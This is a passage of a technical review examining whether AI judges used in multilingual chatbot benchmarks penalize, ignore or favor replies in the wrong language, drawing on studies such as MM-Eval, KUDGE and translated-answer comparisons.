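| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 0.59 | 45 | 1.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 1.04 | 154 | 5.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 126 | 4.54 | 158 | 5.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 160 | 5.69 | 160 | 5.69 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 158 | 5.09 | 160 | 4.83 |

For the last two columns, Masala and colleagues followed each instruction with a request to answer only in Romanian, and Mistral's score rose almost fivefold. Its 27 Romanian answers in the original run must have averaged about 6, since all the others counted as 0, so its low total was mostly due to answering in the wrong language rather than to bad Romanian. But the added request changed the replies, so the table doesn't show how GPT-4o would have scored Mistral's English answers. To know that, readers would need the scores from before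 the zeros were applied.

### A detailed English answer against a short Hungarian one

The reports so far involve pointwise judging, but pairwise judges can make the same mistake even when the other reply is in the right language. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 1,573 prompts built at SambaNova Systems, an AI hardware and software company. Eight of its 14 categories are languages: Arabic, Hungarian, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Slovenian, Thai and Turkish. GPT-4o compared each model's reply with one GPT-4o had written, with the two shown in random order.

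The team noticed that the judge sometimes picked a model that hadn't followed instructions. They illustrate this with a prompt that asks how the economy works and requests a reply in Hungarian. The judge prefers one model's detailed English answer with bulleted lists over another's concise answer in Hungarian.

The user explicitly requests Hungarian here, so the judge could have marked the English answer down just for breaking an instruction. An English reply to a question written in Hungarian, without an explicit request, might score even higher. But the English answer is also longer and more detailed. Raju and colleagues saw GPT-4o favor wordy explanations on coding prompts too, even when the code was worse. The judge may have detected the wrong language but given more weight to the extra detail.

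The team writes that it changed the judge prompt "to specifically penalize" replies in the incorrect language, but the wording in the paper's appendix is milder. Under that prompt, the judge should choose the assistant that follows the instructions and answers the question better, "as well as answering in the desired language of the user." Language is therefore one of several criteria, with no guidance on how heavily to penalize a wrong-language reply or whether the wrong language should decide the comparison.

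In the same prompt, the team also told the judge to focus only on the correctness of the response. They added this because of the coding problem, but it could lead the judge to overlook the language criterion, since an explanation of the economy can be correct even if it is in English.

Raju and colleagues don't compare results from the old and new prompts, so the effect of the change is unknown. Their final ranking of ten models correlated at 0.915 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, but this figure covers all 14 categories, including law, medicine and coding. It is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge had stopped rewarding English answers to Hungarian requests.

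Other SambaNova researchers had formed a better impression a few months earlier. For *SambaLingo* (2024), a project to adapt models to new languages, native speakers read a few of GPT-4's explanations of its verdicts and agreed unanimously that it clearly understood the content. This is compatible with the later account, because a judge that understands both languages can follow an English answer as easily as a Hungarian one, and reading the answer would not reveal the user's difficulty to it.

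### Other judges and later reports

Judges other than GPT models have this problem too. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that Prometheus 2, an open judge model trained on English data, favors responses that contain English or are written in it when it judges Korean evaluations. The evidence is a comparison with Mistral, the model from which Prometheus 2 was made. The average count of English characters was 765.6 in cases where Prometheus 2 was wrong and Mistral was right, and 673 in the opposite cases. This difference of about 14% could partly reflect a preference for longer answers, since a longer answer to a technical question tends to contain more English characters.

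*Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) describes a related error in a task where mixing languages was the goal. Some models often wrote fluently in a single language instead. Human raters put these models last and second to last, while GPT-4o strongly preferred them. The paper attributes this to people following the guidelines and looking first for the mixture. The judge may have just rewarded fluency. This can't account for all the disagreement, because GPT-4o also put a translation model last that people had ranked second, and the paper has no firm explanation for that.

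By 2025, some teams no longer relied on the judge to notice a reply's language. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 5 and combined its scores with the language checks from Marchisio and colleagues, so that a model lost points for replying in the wrong language. Devine had made a smaller change, adding a sentence to the judge prompt. Such precautions show that researchers expected the problem, but they aren't new observations of it. A team that corrects the scores automatically has less reason to find out how the judge alone would have scored wrong-language replies.

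*Bielik 7B v0.1* (2024), a report on a Polish model, listed the share of each model's replies that were in Polish beside its score on a Polish MT-Bench, so readers can at least see which scores to distrust.

Reports of judges that did penalize a switch are harder to find. The closest is *KOFFVQA* (2025), a benchmark of Korean questions about images, which mostly used Gemma 2 9B as the judge. The team read the replies and found that many models that excel in English either wrote incoherent Korean or answered in English. The paper describes both as failures to answer the question, which suggests that the English replies scored badly. It also reports that the judge was about 89% accurate across all replies, but its accuracy on English replies could be much lower.

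Reports in either direction may be scarce because most teams do little to check their judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed how papers validate multilingual judges. One paper's only check was to have GPT-4 summarize its own explanations at each score level, with no agreement figure and no breakdown by language. Its claim that the judge was reliable came from tests on the English MT-Bench. Summarizing explanations would be unlikely to reveal a judge that overlooks the language of a reply, because the explanations may never mention it, as in the wedding example.

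The survey also reports that when GPT-4 ranked the same responses five times in different orders, only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses kept the same rank in all five trials. This is a reason to be careful with single examples, since GPT-3.5 might have given the wedding reply a lower score on another attempt.

Some judges ignore language by design. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) studies how well models can assess their own answers when the question and answer are in different languages. Its judge, an open multilingual model called M-Prometheus-14B, checks only whether an answer is correct. It receives reference answers in English and in the response language, and a separate label records whether the response is in the requested language. Full credit for a correct English answer is appropriate in this setup, but it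 is misleading on Ko-MT-Bench, where the score is meant to reflect how well a chatbot serves people who write to it in Korean.

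## Tests of judges against planted errors and human ratings

To measure how often a judge is lenient toward language errors, researchers need replies for which they already know the right verdict. They can plant a language error in a good reply and check whether the judge prefers the original, or have people score real replies and compare the judge's scores with theirs. Planted errors are artificial, but the right verdict is clear. Human scores cover errors that models really make, but a reply that people dislike often has several faults at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of language.

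### Foreign words inserted into good replies

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built *MM-EVAL*, a set of 4,981 pairs of replies for testing judges and reward models, which are models trained to score a reply's quality with a single number. Its Language Hallucination subset tests for stray foreign words and has 1,203 pairs in seven languages: Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. The team made each of these pairs in four steps.

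1. GPT-4o translated an English prompt from MT-Bench or one of two other test sets, and native speakers among the authors corrected the translation.
2. GPT-4o answered the translated prompt. The authors then improved the answer or discarded it.
3. GPT-4o made a worse copy of the answer by inserting words from other languages.
4. The authors checked that the worse copy contained convincing language errors.

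One Basque prompt is about whether a city should invest in more urban parks, and it includes summaries of two reports on them. The worse reply has ten foreign insertions, including "mental health," "public-private collaborations" and the Spanish-looking "gestion." It also has a Basque noun on the wrong side of its adjectives, so the foreign words aren't the only sign of a problem.

A judge gets a pair right if it prefers the clean reply, so guessing would score 50%. A reward model scores the two replies separately and is right if it scores the clean one higher. The paper doesn't explain how it counts ties, but the results imply that a tie, or a verdict the software couldn't read, earns half a point. For example, GPT-4's 86.72% in Spanish equals 166.5 of 192 pairs.

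The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of the judges got right. The last two rows are reward models.

| Judge | All | Arabic | Basque | Bengali | Catalan | Korean | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.7 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 75.8 | 62.7 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 68.4 | 74.5 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 82.6 | 90.3 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 79.9 |
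| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 72.7 | 77.4 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 86.6 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 83.7 | 89.8 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 78.9 |
| FsfairX 8B | 87.8 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 92.7 | 87.6 |

GPT-3.5, the judge that gave full marks to the English reply about a wedding, did little better than guessing. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 in every language. This matters because Lushtaku and colleagues list this GPT-4o version as the original judge for m-Arena-Hard 0.1.

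Self-Taught Evaluator, an open judge built on Llama 3.1 70B, did best, getting 97.6% of the pairs right. Yet it scored about ten points below GPT-4o on MM-Eval's ordinary chat replies and 27 points below on questions about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order. A judge's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch foreign words. The five reward models ranged from 70.8% to 87.8%.

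These accuracies look better than they are, since a judge that notices nothing still gets half the pairs right. Suppose a judge spots the foreign words in a share d of the pairs, always prefers the clean reply when it does, and guesses otherwise. Then:

accuracy = d + (1 − d) / 2, so d = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this estimate, GPT-3.5 detected the problem in about 7% of pairs, GPT-4o in 38%, GPT-4 in 65% and Self-Taught Evaluator in 95%. The estimate is crude because a judge might detect the foreign words but treat them as acceptable. Even then, it would be failing to penalize them.

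### Why a judge can pass and still accept an English reply

All the errors in this subset are word-level. A reply full of inserted words reads badly in any language, so a judge can reject it for its style without considering which language the user expects. But a reply written wholly in English can be fluent, so a judge that scores on style may not penalize it.

Another experiment with planted errors suggests that some reward models do respond mainly to style. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had an annotator add false information to good Korean replies, for example by moving the start of Japanese colonial rule from 1910 to 1110. They kept 54 replies in which three reviewers all recognized the error. Two reward models, FsfairX and OffsetBias, preferred the true version in 39% and 43% of pairs. With so few pairs, neither result is distinguishable from guessing.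 The same models scored 87.8% and 84.2% on MM-Eval's foreign words, so they evidently could detect stray words in a text but not false information in a fluent one.

In the same experiment, the judges caught more errors when they could also see the original reply without the error. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the false replies one at a time, each identified the error in 9 of 54 cases. With the original beside the false reply, GPT-4o identified it in 26 cases and Claude in 32. If the same is true of language errors, MM-Eval's results for judges that compare two replies overstate how often those judges would notice foreign words in MT-Bench's pointwise mode.

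The two replies in an MM-Eval pair also have nearly the same content, so a judge that took off only a tenth of a point for foreign words would pass every pair. On a real benchmark, an English reply may be more detailed or accurate than its rival, and such a small penalty wouldn't stop it from winning.

MM-Eval could also overstate how often judges accept wrong-language replies. A judge might overlook three English words in a long Korean reply but mark down a reply entirely in English, which is much harder to miss. MM-Eval's results therefore don't give an upper or a lower limit on how often judges accept such replies. Tests with translated answers, such as those by Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, and in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), come closer to measuring this.

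### Lower scores for good replies in less common languages

An English reply may also win because the judge underrates the reply in the expected language. Another part of MM-Eval helps check for this, using prompts that ask for a reading test in one of 122 languages. The good reply is a sensible test from a human-translated collection, and the bad one combines a passage, a question and answer choices that don't belong together. Since the content is the same in every language, a fair judge should score it the same in each.

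Son and colleagues measured this with a language consistency index. For each language i, they took the gap ΔSᵢ between the average score of the good replies and that of the bad ones, then compared it with the largest gap in any language:

LCI = (1/N) × Σ (ΔSᵢ / ΔS_max)

Here N is the number of languages. If a judge scores good responses four points above bad ones in English but only two points above in Amharic, its index over those two languages is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A perfectly consistent judge would score 1. The proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models generally scored no higher than 0.6.

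In languages with little text online, good replies tended to score lower and bad ones higher, which narrowed the gap between them. Prometheus 2 gave one reading test 5 out of 5 in English and 1 out of 5 in Malayalam. Its explanation for the lower score included a complaint about a question on a device's battery life, which wasn't in the text.

Every reply in this test was in the language the user requested, so the results don't show how judges treat wrong-language replies. But they suggest that an English reply in the wrong place could win even if the judge doesn't favor English itself. If a judge can't recognize a good answer in Malayalam, an English answer to the same question is more likely to beat it.

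### Human scores for Korean replies

Son, Ko and colleagues created KUDGE, a collection of scored replies to 90 questions about Korean culture and society, to compare AI judges with people. The replies came from 31 models, including GPT-4, HyperCLOVA X and English-centered models such as Falcon. Fifteen native Korean speakers, including five of the study's authors, scored the replies from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. Two people scored each reply. If their scores were no more than a point apart, the team averaged them. Otherwise, it dropped the reply, which left 2,506 replies in the collection.

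The team then read 15% of these replies, or about 376, and found that 149, roughly two in five, contained non-Korean characters or sentences. That share reflects the choice of models and is a poor guide to newer ones. In the printed example, nearly every phrase of a Korean answer about low birth rates contains English, as in "저출산 probleM(Low Fertility Problem)". The team put another 105 replies in a group called incomplete answers, meant for refusals and baseless claims, but the example from that group is wholly in English. The 149 therefore include Korean replies with English mixed in, and may leave out some replies written wholly in the wrong language.

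To see whether judges had particular trouble with these replies, the team used the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers follow the same distribution. The numbers here are a judge's errors, meaning its score minus the human score. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of errors no larger than x. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two curves:

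D = max over x of |F_all(x) − F_foreign(x)|

Suppose 80% of a judge's scores for all replies are at most one point above the human score, compared with only 60% of its scores for replies with foreign text. D is then at least 0.20, the difference between those two shares. With groups of 2,506 and 149, a D of about 0.11 is significant at the 5% level under the standard approximation.

The study describes the results for four judges in detail. The table also shows how often each judge came within half a point of the human score on the full set. Guessing would come that close 30.9% of the time.

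| Judge | Within half a point of humans | Correlation with humans | Pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 0.62 | Balanced, close to a normal distribution |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.5% | 0.59 | Tends to score higher than humans |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 34.6% | 0.39 | Tends to score higher than humans; largest shift on faulty replies |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 0.20 | Tends to score higher than humans |

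Son, Ko and colleagues report that the judges' errors on replies with foreign text or incomplete answers differ significantly from their errors on the full set. They conclude that judges fail to detect and penalize unwanted language.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. D measures only the size of the difference between two curves, so a judge too harsh on English text could get the same value as one too lenient. Three of the four judges tend to score higher than humans, which makes leniency more likely for them. A bigger problem is that replies with foreign text are probably worse in other ways too, because weak models wrote many of them. The same study found that smaller judges overrate poor replies in general, so EXAONE could show a large shift on these 149 replies even if it treated their language exactly as humans did. A fairer test would compare these replies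 with all-Korean replies that have the same human scores.

Dropping the replies on which raters disagreed may also have removed some of the most informative cases. For example, if one rater gave a helpful English answer a score of 1 because it wasn't in Korean and the other gave it a 4 for its content, KUDGE leaves it out.

The evidence that Prometheus 2 favors English has a similar weakness. The replies that only Prometheus 2 misjudged contained more English than those that only Mistral, its parent model, misjudged, but this would also happen if Prometheus 2 scored English text too low. The comparison is also unbalanced because Mistral 7B failed to give its score in the required format 64% of the time, compared with 8% for Prometheus 2.

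On MM-Eval, the larger Prometheus 2 chose the Korean reply without foreign words over the one with them in 79.7% of pairs. If it is biased toward English, the bias apparently applies to long stretches of English rather than scattered words. It would then pass the planted-error test but still accept wrong-language replies.

### Judges released in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared many newer judges with human raters, but mostly on overall quality. Tests outside English are still uncommon. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mention AI judges, but only 33 of these use them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings.

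In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained open judges on data written in six languages. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got 77.3% of all MM-Eval pairs right, against 71.9% for a newer version of GPT-4o, and the team describes its judges as particularly strong on the Language Hallucination pairs. But how a judge scores foreign words also depends on its instructions. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* used the same 14-billion-parameter judge with an explicit instruction in the rubric not to penalize a reply for mixing languages or being in a different one.

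A single MM-Eval score can also hide a judge's weakness in one category. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) pools all the categories within each language before averaging, so a judge that fails to notice foreign words can make up for it by doing well on math.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,205 pairs of replies in English, French, Hindi, Norwegian, Spanish, Urdu and Yoruba. Human annotators had compared the replies on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, but there was no separate criterion for the language of the reply. An annotator who saw an English answer to a Hindi question could have marked it down under relevance, naturalness or overall quality, and the labels wouldn't show why.

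Polling several judges is a common way to make judging more reliable, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. If the leading judges miss the same language errors, a majority vote probably won't correct them.

Reading the judges' explanations is no more reliable a check. In a sample of wrong verdicts, people who saw only the explanation could tell which reply the judge had chosen 87% of the time, but the explanation pointed to the right verdict only 2% of the time. The explanations coherently supported the wrong verdicts, much as GPT-3.5 praised the politeness of the English wedding reply.

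Lushtaku and colleagues checked newer judges, such as Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash, against votes from public chatbot arenas. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In English, the two judges each reached 0.17. The team got only 0.2 when they voted on 200 English and French prompts themselves, so the judges' scores are less bad than they sound. The team then tested three open judges on up to 200 votes per language and dropped three languages in which they couldn't rule out chance agreement.

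This is a sensible minimum standard, but it can't show whether a judge penalizes wrong-language replies. Suppose 4 of 200 comparisons in Korean include one. A judge that got all four wrong would have agreement two percentage points lower than one that got all four right, but the margin of error with 200 votes is about seven points either way. A judge could therefore have one of the highest kappas in the study and still accept every English reply.

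Judges and people can also disagree for other reasons. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test by government AI institutes and offices from several countries. Two open models answered prompts in ten languages, and people and an AI judge labeled the replies as acceptable or not. The models mixed languages in every language except English and French, yet the judge disagreed with people more often on French replies (8.3%) than on Korean ones (6.7%). The most common source of disagreement was replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted.

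### How people mark wrong-language replies

Ideally, a language penalty would match users' opinion of the reply, but there is little direct evidence of how many points people take off. Some studies set the score in advance. For example, Chen and colleagues told their raters to give 0 to any reply in the wrong language, so those zeros don't measure the raters' own opinions.

KUDGE's raters had more freedom. Their rubrics covered cultural accuracy and features of Korean such as honorifics, which an English answer can hardly show. The raters ranked two small models tuned for Korean, EEVE 10.8B and KULLM3, above much larger multilingual ones, including Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 1.5 72B. They may have done so because they marked down English text, or because the Korean models knew more about Korea or wrote better Korean. The study reports how far judges' scores were from human scores on the 149 replies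 with foreign text, but not the human scores themselves.

Human raters may notice a language error but have no label for it. In the joint safety test, one model answered a Telugu question about a private individual partly in English, with invented facts about the actress Reese Witherspoon. The annotators noted the language switch in their comments, but the labels recorded only whether a reply was acceptable, whether it was a refusal, or that neither question applied. Vij and colleagues suggest adding labels for problems such as mixed-language output, which would let later studies check whether judges and people agree about it.

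People accept some foreign text. While testing their method for blocking wrong-language words, Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which human annotators considered the English in a non-English reply natural and appropriate. The method allowed the English in 86.7% of these cases but would have blocked it in the rest. A judge that took off points for every English word would also penalize wording that people accept. It is unclear from these studies whether a typical Korean reader would take off one point or all of them for a reply entirely in English.

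## Tests in which only the language of the answer changes

A judge may fail to penalize an English answer to a Korean question either because it favors English or because it ignores language and scores only the content. Suppose a judge gives a Korean answer 7 out of 10. If it gives an English version of the same answer 8, it favors English, and if it gives 7 again, it ignores language. It penalizes the wrong language only if it gives the English version less than 7.

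A model can score higher by switching from Korean to English either because its English answers are better or because the judge gives English higher scores even when the answers are equally good. A study that finds no such bias in the judge rules out only the second reason.

To isolate the effect of language, researchers have AI judges score parallel answers, which have the same content in different languages. Most of these researchers treat equal scores as the ideal, but in a chat benchmark, an answer in the wrong language should score lower.

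### An English answer against one in another language

*Fairness or Fluency?* used 11,478 questions from MMMLU, the translated exam, keeping only those whose options contain ordinary text rather than just formulas. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya Expanse 32B, compared the correct option with a wrong one. One option was in English and the other in one of 14 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Yoruba. The judges could not call a tie. All except GPT-5.1 judged every pair in both orders.

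The question was sometimes in English and sometimes in the other language. For each case, the team measured the preference for English as a difference in accuracy:

English preference = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

Suppose that on Korean questions a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it is in English and the wrong answer is in Korean, and 70% of the time when the languages are swapped. Its English preference is the difference, 20 points. It chooses the English answer in 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, which is 60% overall if the groups are the same size, compared with 50% for a judge with no preference.

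When the question was in English, most judges tended to favor the English answer. That wouldn't be an error on a chat benchmark, where an English question should get an English answer. When the question was in the other language, the results varied by judge. Aya Expanse 32B tended to favor English for almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B tended to favor the language of the question. Prometheus 2 8x7B tended to favor English for some languages and the language of the question for the rest.

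The paper shows the size of these preferences only in a chart with one point per language. Its statement that some models "almost always" prefer English therefore seems to mean that they prefer it for almost every language tested. It doesn't mean that Aya Expanse chose the English answer in nearly every comparison.

The paper also concludes that most judges favor English overall, but this conclusion rests on an average across the two question languages. Half of that average comes from English questions, where an English answer is appropriate, so it probably overstates the problem for a translated benchmark.

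In another respect, the measure may understate the problem, because a judge that can identify the right answer will usually choose it in any language. If a judge can identify the answer to 80% of the questions and always chooses English on the rest, its English preference is only 20 points. Chat questions often have no single right answer, so such a preference can affect more verdicts.

The prompt also instructed the judges to ignore the language of the answer. Even so, Aya Expanse tended to favor English answers, and M-Prometheus tended to disfavor them. Some judges might penalize English answers more often under the public MT-Bench prompt, which has no such instruction.

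### Whether fluency explains the preference

A judge might favor English simply because English text is more familiar to it. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For an answer of n tokens, where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i, it is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ))

An answer's phrasing can also raise its perplexity. To reduce this effect, the team had the judge model answer the question, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in the style of that answer. They measured perplexity only on the words that carried the content.

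When M-Prometheus compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. It slightly favored the less surprising answer, but that accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. The team predicted the preferences better from perplexity and language together than from perplexity alone. The improvement was largest for Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese. The team concluded that familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias.

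Familiarity may explain more of the preference than this test suggests, because perplexity is based on average surprisal per token, and models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that a Llama model's total surprisal was 2.6 times as high for Hebrew text as for the same text in English, although the per-token averages were almost equal. If the same is true of Yoruba, perplexity understates how unfamiliar the language is to the judge, and the analysis wrongly attributes some of the effect of familiarity to language itself.

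### The same pairs in English, Chinese and a mixture

Yin started from LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. Yin used GPT-4.1 mini to translate every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. The model was instructed to preserve all errors, since correcting the worse answer would make the comparison meaningless.

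Four judges each saw every pair in three versions and two orders, which makes six judgments per item. Each judge also compared the English version of the better answer with its Chinese translation in both orders, which adds two more. Across 419 items, the four judges made 13,408 judgments.

The table shows each judge's accuracy, with half credit for ties, and the share of its verdicts that changed when the pair was in Chinese or in the mixture. For comparison, the last column shows how often the verdict changed when Yin only reversed the order of the English answers. All figures are percentages.

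| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Changed in Chinese | Changed in mixture | Changed by order, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

Changing the language altered between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts. Reversing the order of the answers had about the same effect, so some of the changes were probably in close cases, where any alteration could have changed the verdict.

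All four judges also became less accurate, so instability doesn't explain everything. For GPT-4.1 mini, the published rates imply that about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and 4% from wrong to right. Translation errors don't seem to be the main cause, because the range was still 9.1% to 13.8% without the 19 items that an automatic check flagged as risky.

Reversing the order of the answers changed 18.1% of verdicts on average in the mixed version, compared with 12.1% in English. For Gemini, the figure rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in the mixed version. When a benchmark has many partly English replies, there is therefore even more reason to judge each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does.

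The instruction and both answers changed language together, so none of these comparisons contains a wrong-language reply. The figures show that judges are less reliable in Chinese than in English, but not whether a judge would mark down an English answer to a Chinese question.

### Ties between an English answer and its translation

The comparisons between the English answers and their Chinese translations address this question more directly. Each judge made 838 of these comparisons and could choose either version or call a tie.

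| Judge | English wins | Chinese wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6% | 15.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 4.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 3.7% | 95.6% |

Yin concludes that the judges have no systematic preference for English. The numbers support this, but we would also expect them from judges that are indifferent to language. Yin doesn't state the language of the instruction that the judge saw with the two answers, so we can't tell whether a tie is an error.

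If the instruction was entirely in Chinese or entirely in English, the judges should have penalized the answer in the other language, and every tie means they didn't. In that case, they let a wrong-language reply pass in at least 82% of comparisons. A tie would be the right verdict only if the instruction made both languages acceptable, for example by mixing them.

Verdicts other than ties are harder to interpret. Claude Haiku preferred the Chinese version in 15% of its verdicts, which could reflect an occasional penalty for the wrong language if the instruction was in Chinese, but would mean that it sometimes favored the wrong language if the instruction was in English.

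Yin's prompt may also have encouraged ties, because it told the judges not to favor a language unless the language was directly relevant. A prompt that didn't mention language might produce fewer ties, but the effect might be small, since GPT-4o gave English answers on the Romanian MT-Bench the same score with and without a request to penalize them.

### Scores for the same content in 23 languages

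Zhou and colleagues tested pointwise judging with instructions and answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and from its human translations into 22 other languages. Four prompted judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored it on their own scales, which the team standardized. The table gives averages for eight of the languages.

| Language | Prompted judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardized) |
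|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Korean | 3.46 | 0.07 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The team describes the shift for prompted judges as about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Much of it comes from Hindi, which ranks first. The gap between Greek, in second place, and Italian, in last, is only 0.31 points. Reward models gave English the lowest score of all 23 languages. The pattern also held for two newer prompted judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B. On two parts of the test set, their scores ranged by 0.55 to 1.28 points across languages, and English was always among the three lowest.

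The apparent preference for other languages over English in these results may depend on which answers were scored. The team used only the worse answer from each RewardBench pair, because the better ones tend to cluster near the top of the scale. A judge that is weaker in Hindi may miss more of the flaws in these answers. Good answers might show the opposite pattern, as they did in MM-Eval's reading tests.

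The team's explanation is that judges give higher scores when they are uncertain. On average across the reward models, languages whose text was less predictable to the models tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But within a single language, less predictable answers to chat questions mostly got lower scores, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

The instruction, the answer and the judge prompt were always in the same language in this study, so the table's 0.21-point gap between the two languages can't be read as an automatic penalty for answering a Korean question in English. A penalty of that size, about 5 points out of 100 when converted from the 1–5 scale, would also be hard to distinguish from other effects. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score the same Arena-Hard answers on different scales, and changing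 the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the average by 4.1 points out of 100.

Pairwise tests don't reveal shifts like these. If a judge adds the same bonus to every Ukrainian answer, the bonus cancels out when the judge compares two Ukrainian answers. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked safety-related pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues applied one passing score to all languages, the model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

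### Tests of consistency across languages

Other studies use parallel answers to check whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five judges evaluate correct reference answers in up to 25 languages. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. The average kappa was about 0.3.

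That average understates how consistent the judges were. All the answers were correct, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and kappa treats most of the resulting agreement as chance. On the translation task, Aya Expanse 32B accepted 92.6% of answers and had a kappa of 0.13. Those two figures imply that the model gave the same verdict on an answer in any two languages about 88% of the time.

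*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) avoided this problem by using one right and one wrong answer to each exam question, in 23 languages. The judges were GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, which outputs the probability of each verdict instead of writing text. GPT-6.1's verdicts matched its English ones 97.8% of the time (kappa 0.95), Jev's 93.4% and Qwen's 85.7%. Jev's agreement dropped to 77.5% in Yoruba.

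Jev and Qwen also made different kinds of errors in languages with few resources. Jev mostly accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English, which fits the leniency that Zhou and colleagues found. Qwen mostly rejected right answers that it had accepted in English, so judges are not always more lenient in these languages.

GPT-6.1's consistency supports comparing scores between languages, but it doesn't show that the judge would penalize an English answer to a Korean question. The question and answer were again in the same language, and a judge that completely ignored language would also be very consistent.

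### Changing the question and the answer separately

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing replies that don't match the user's language. It tested 17 reward models on African American Language and mainstream American English, varying the dialect of the prompt and the answer separately. The models tended to prefer mainstream answers even when the prompt was in African American Language. If judges treat languages as these models treat dialects, a Korean answer may not win even when the user writes in Korean.

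However, the test used software to turn mainstream text into African American Language, and speakers had rated such output only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues scored human-written pairs without a prompt, 11 of the 17 models no longer preferred the mainstream version, and most of these leaned the other way. Awkward text could therefore explain some of the apparent preference. Machine-translated answers could lose for the same reason, although in Yin's comparisons the translated Chinese version won more often than the English original.

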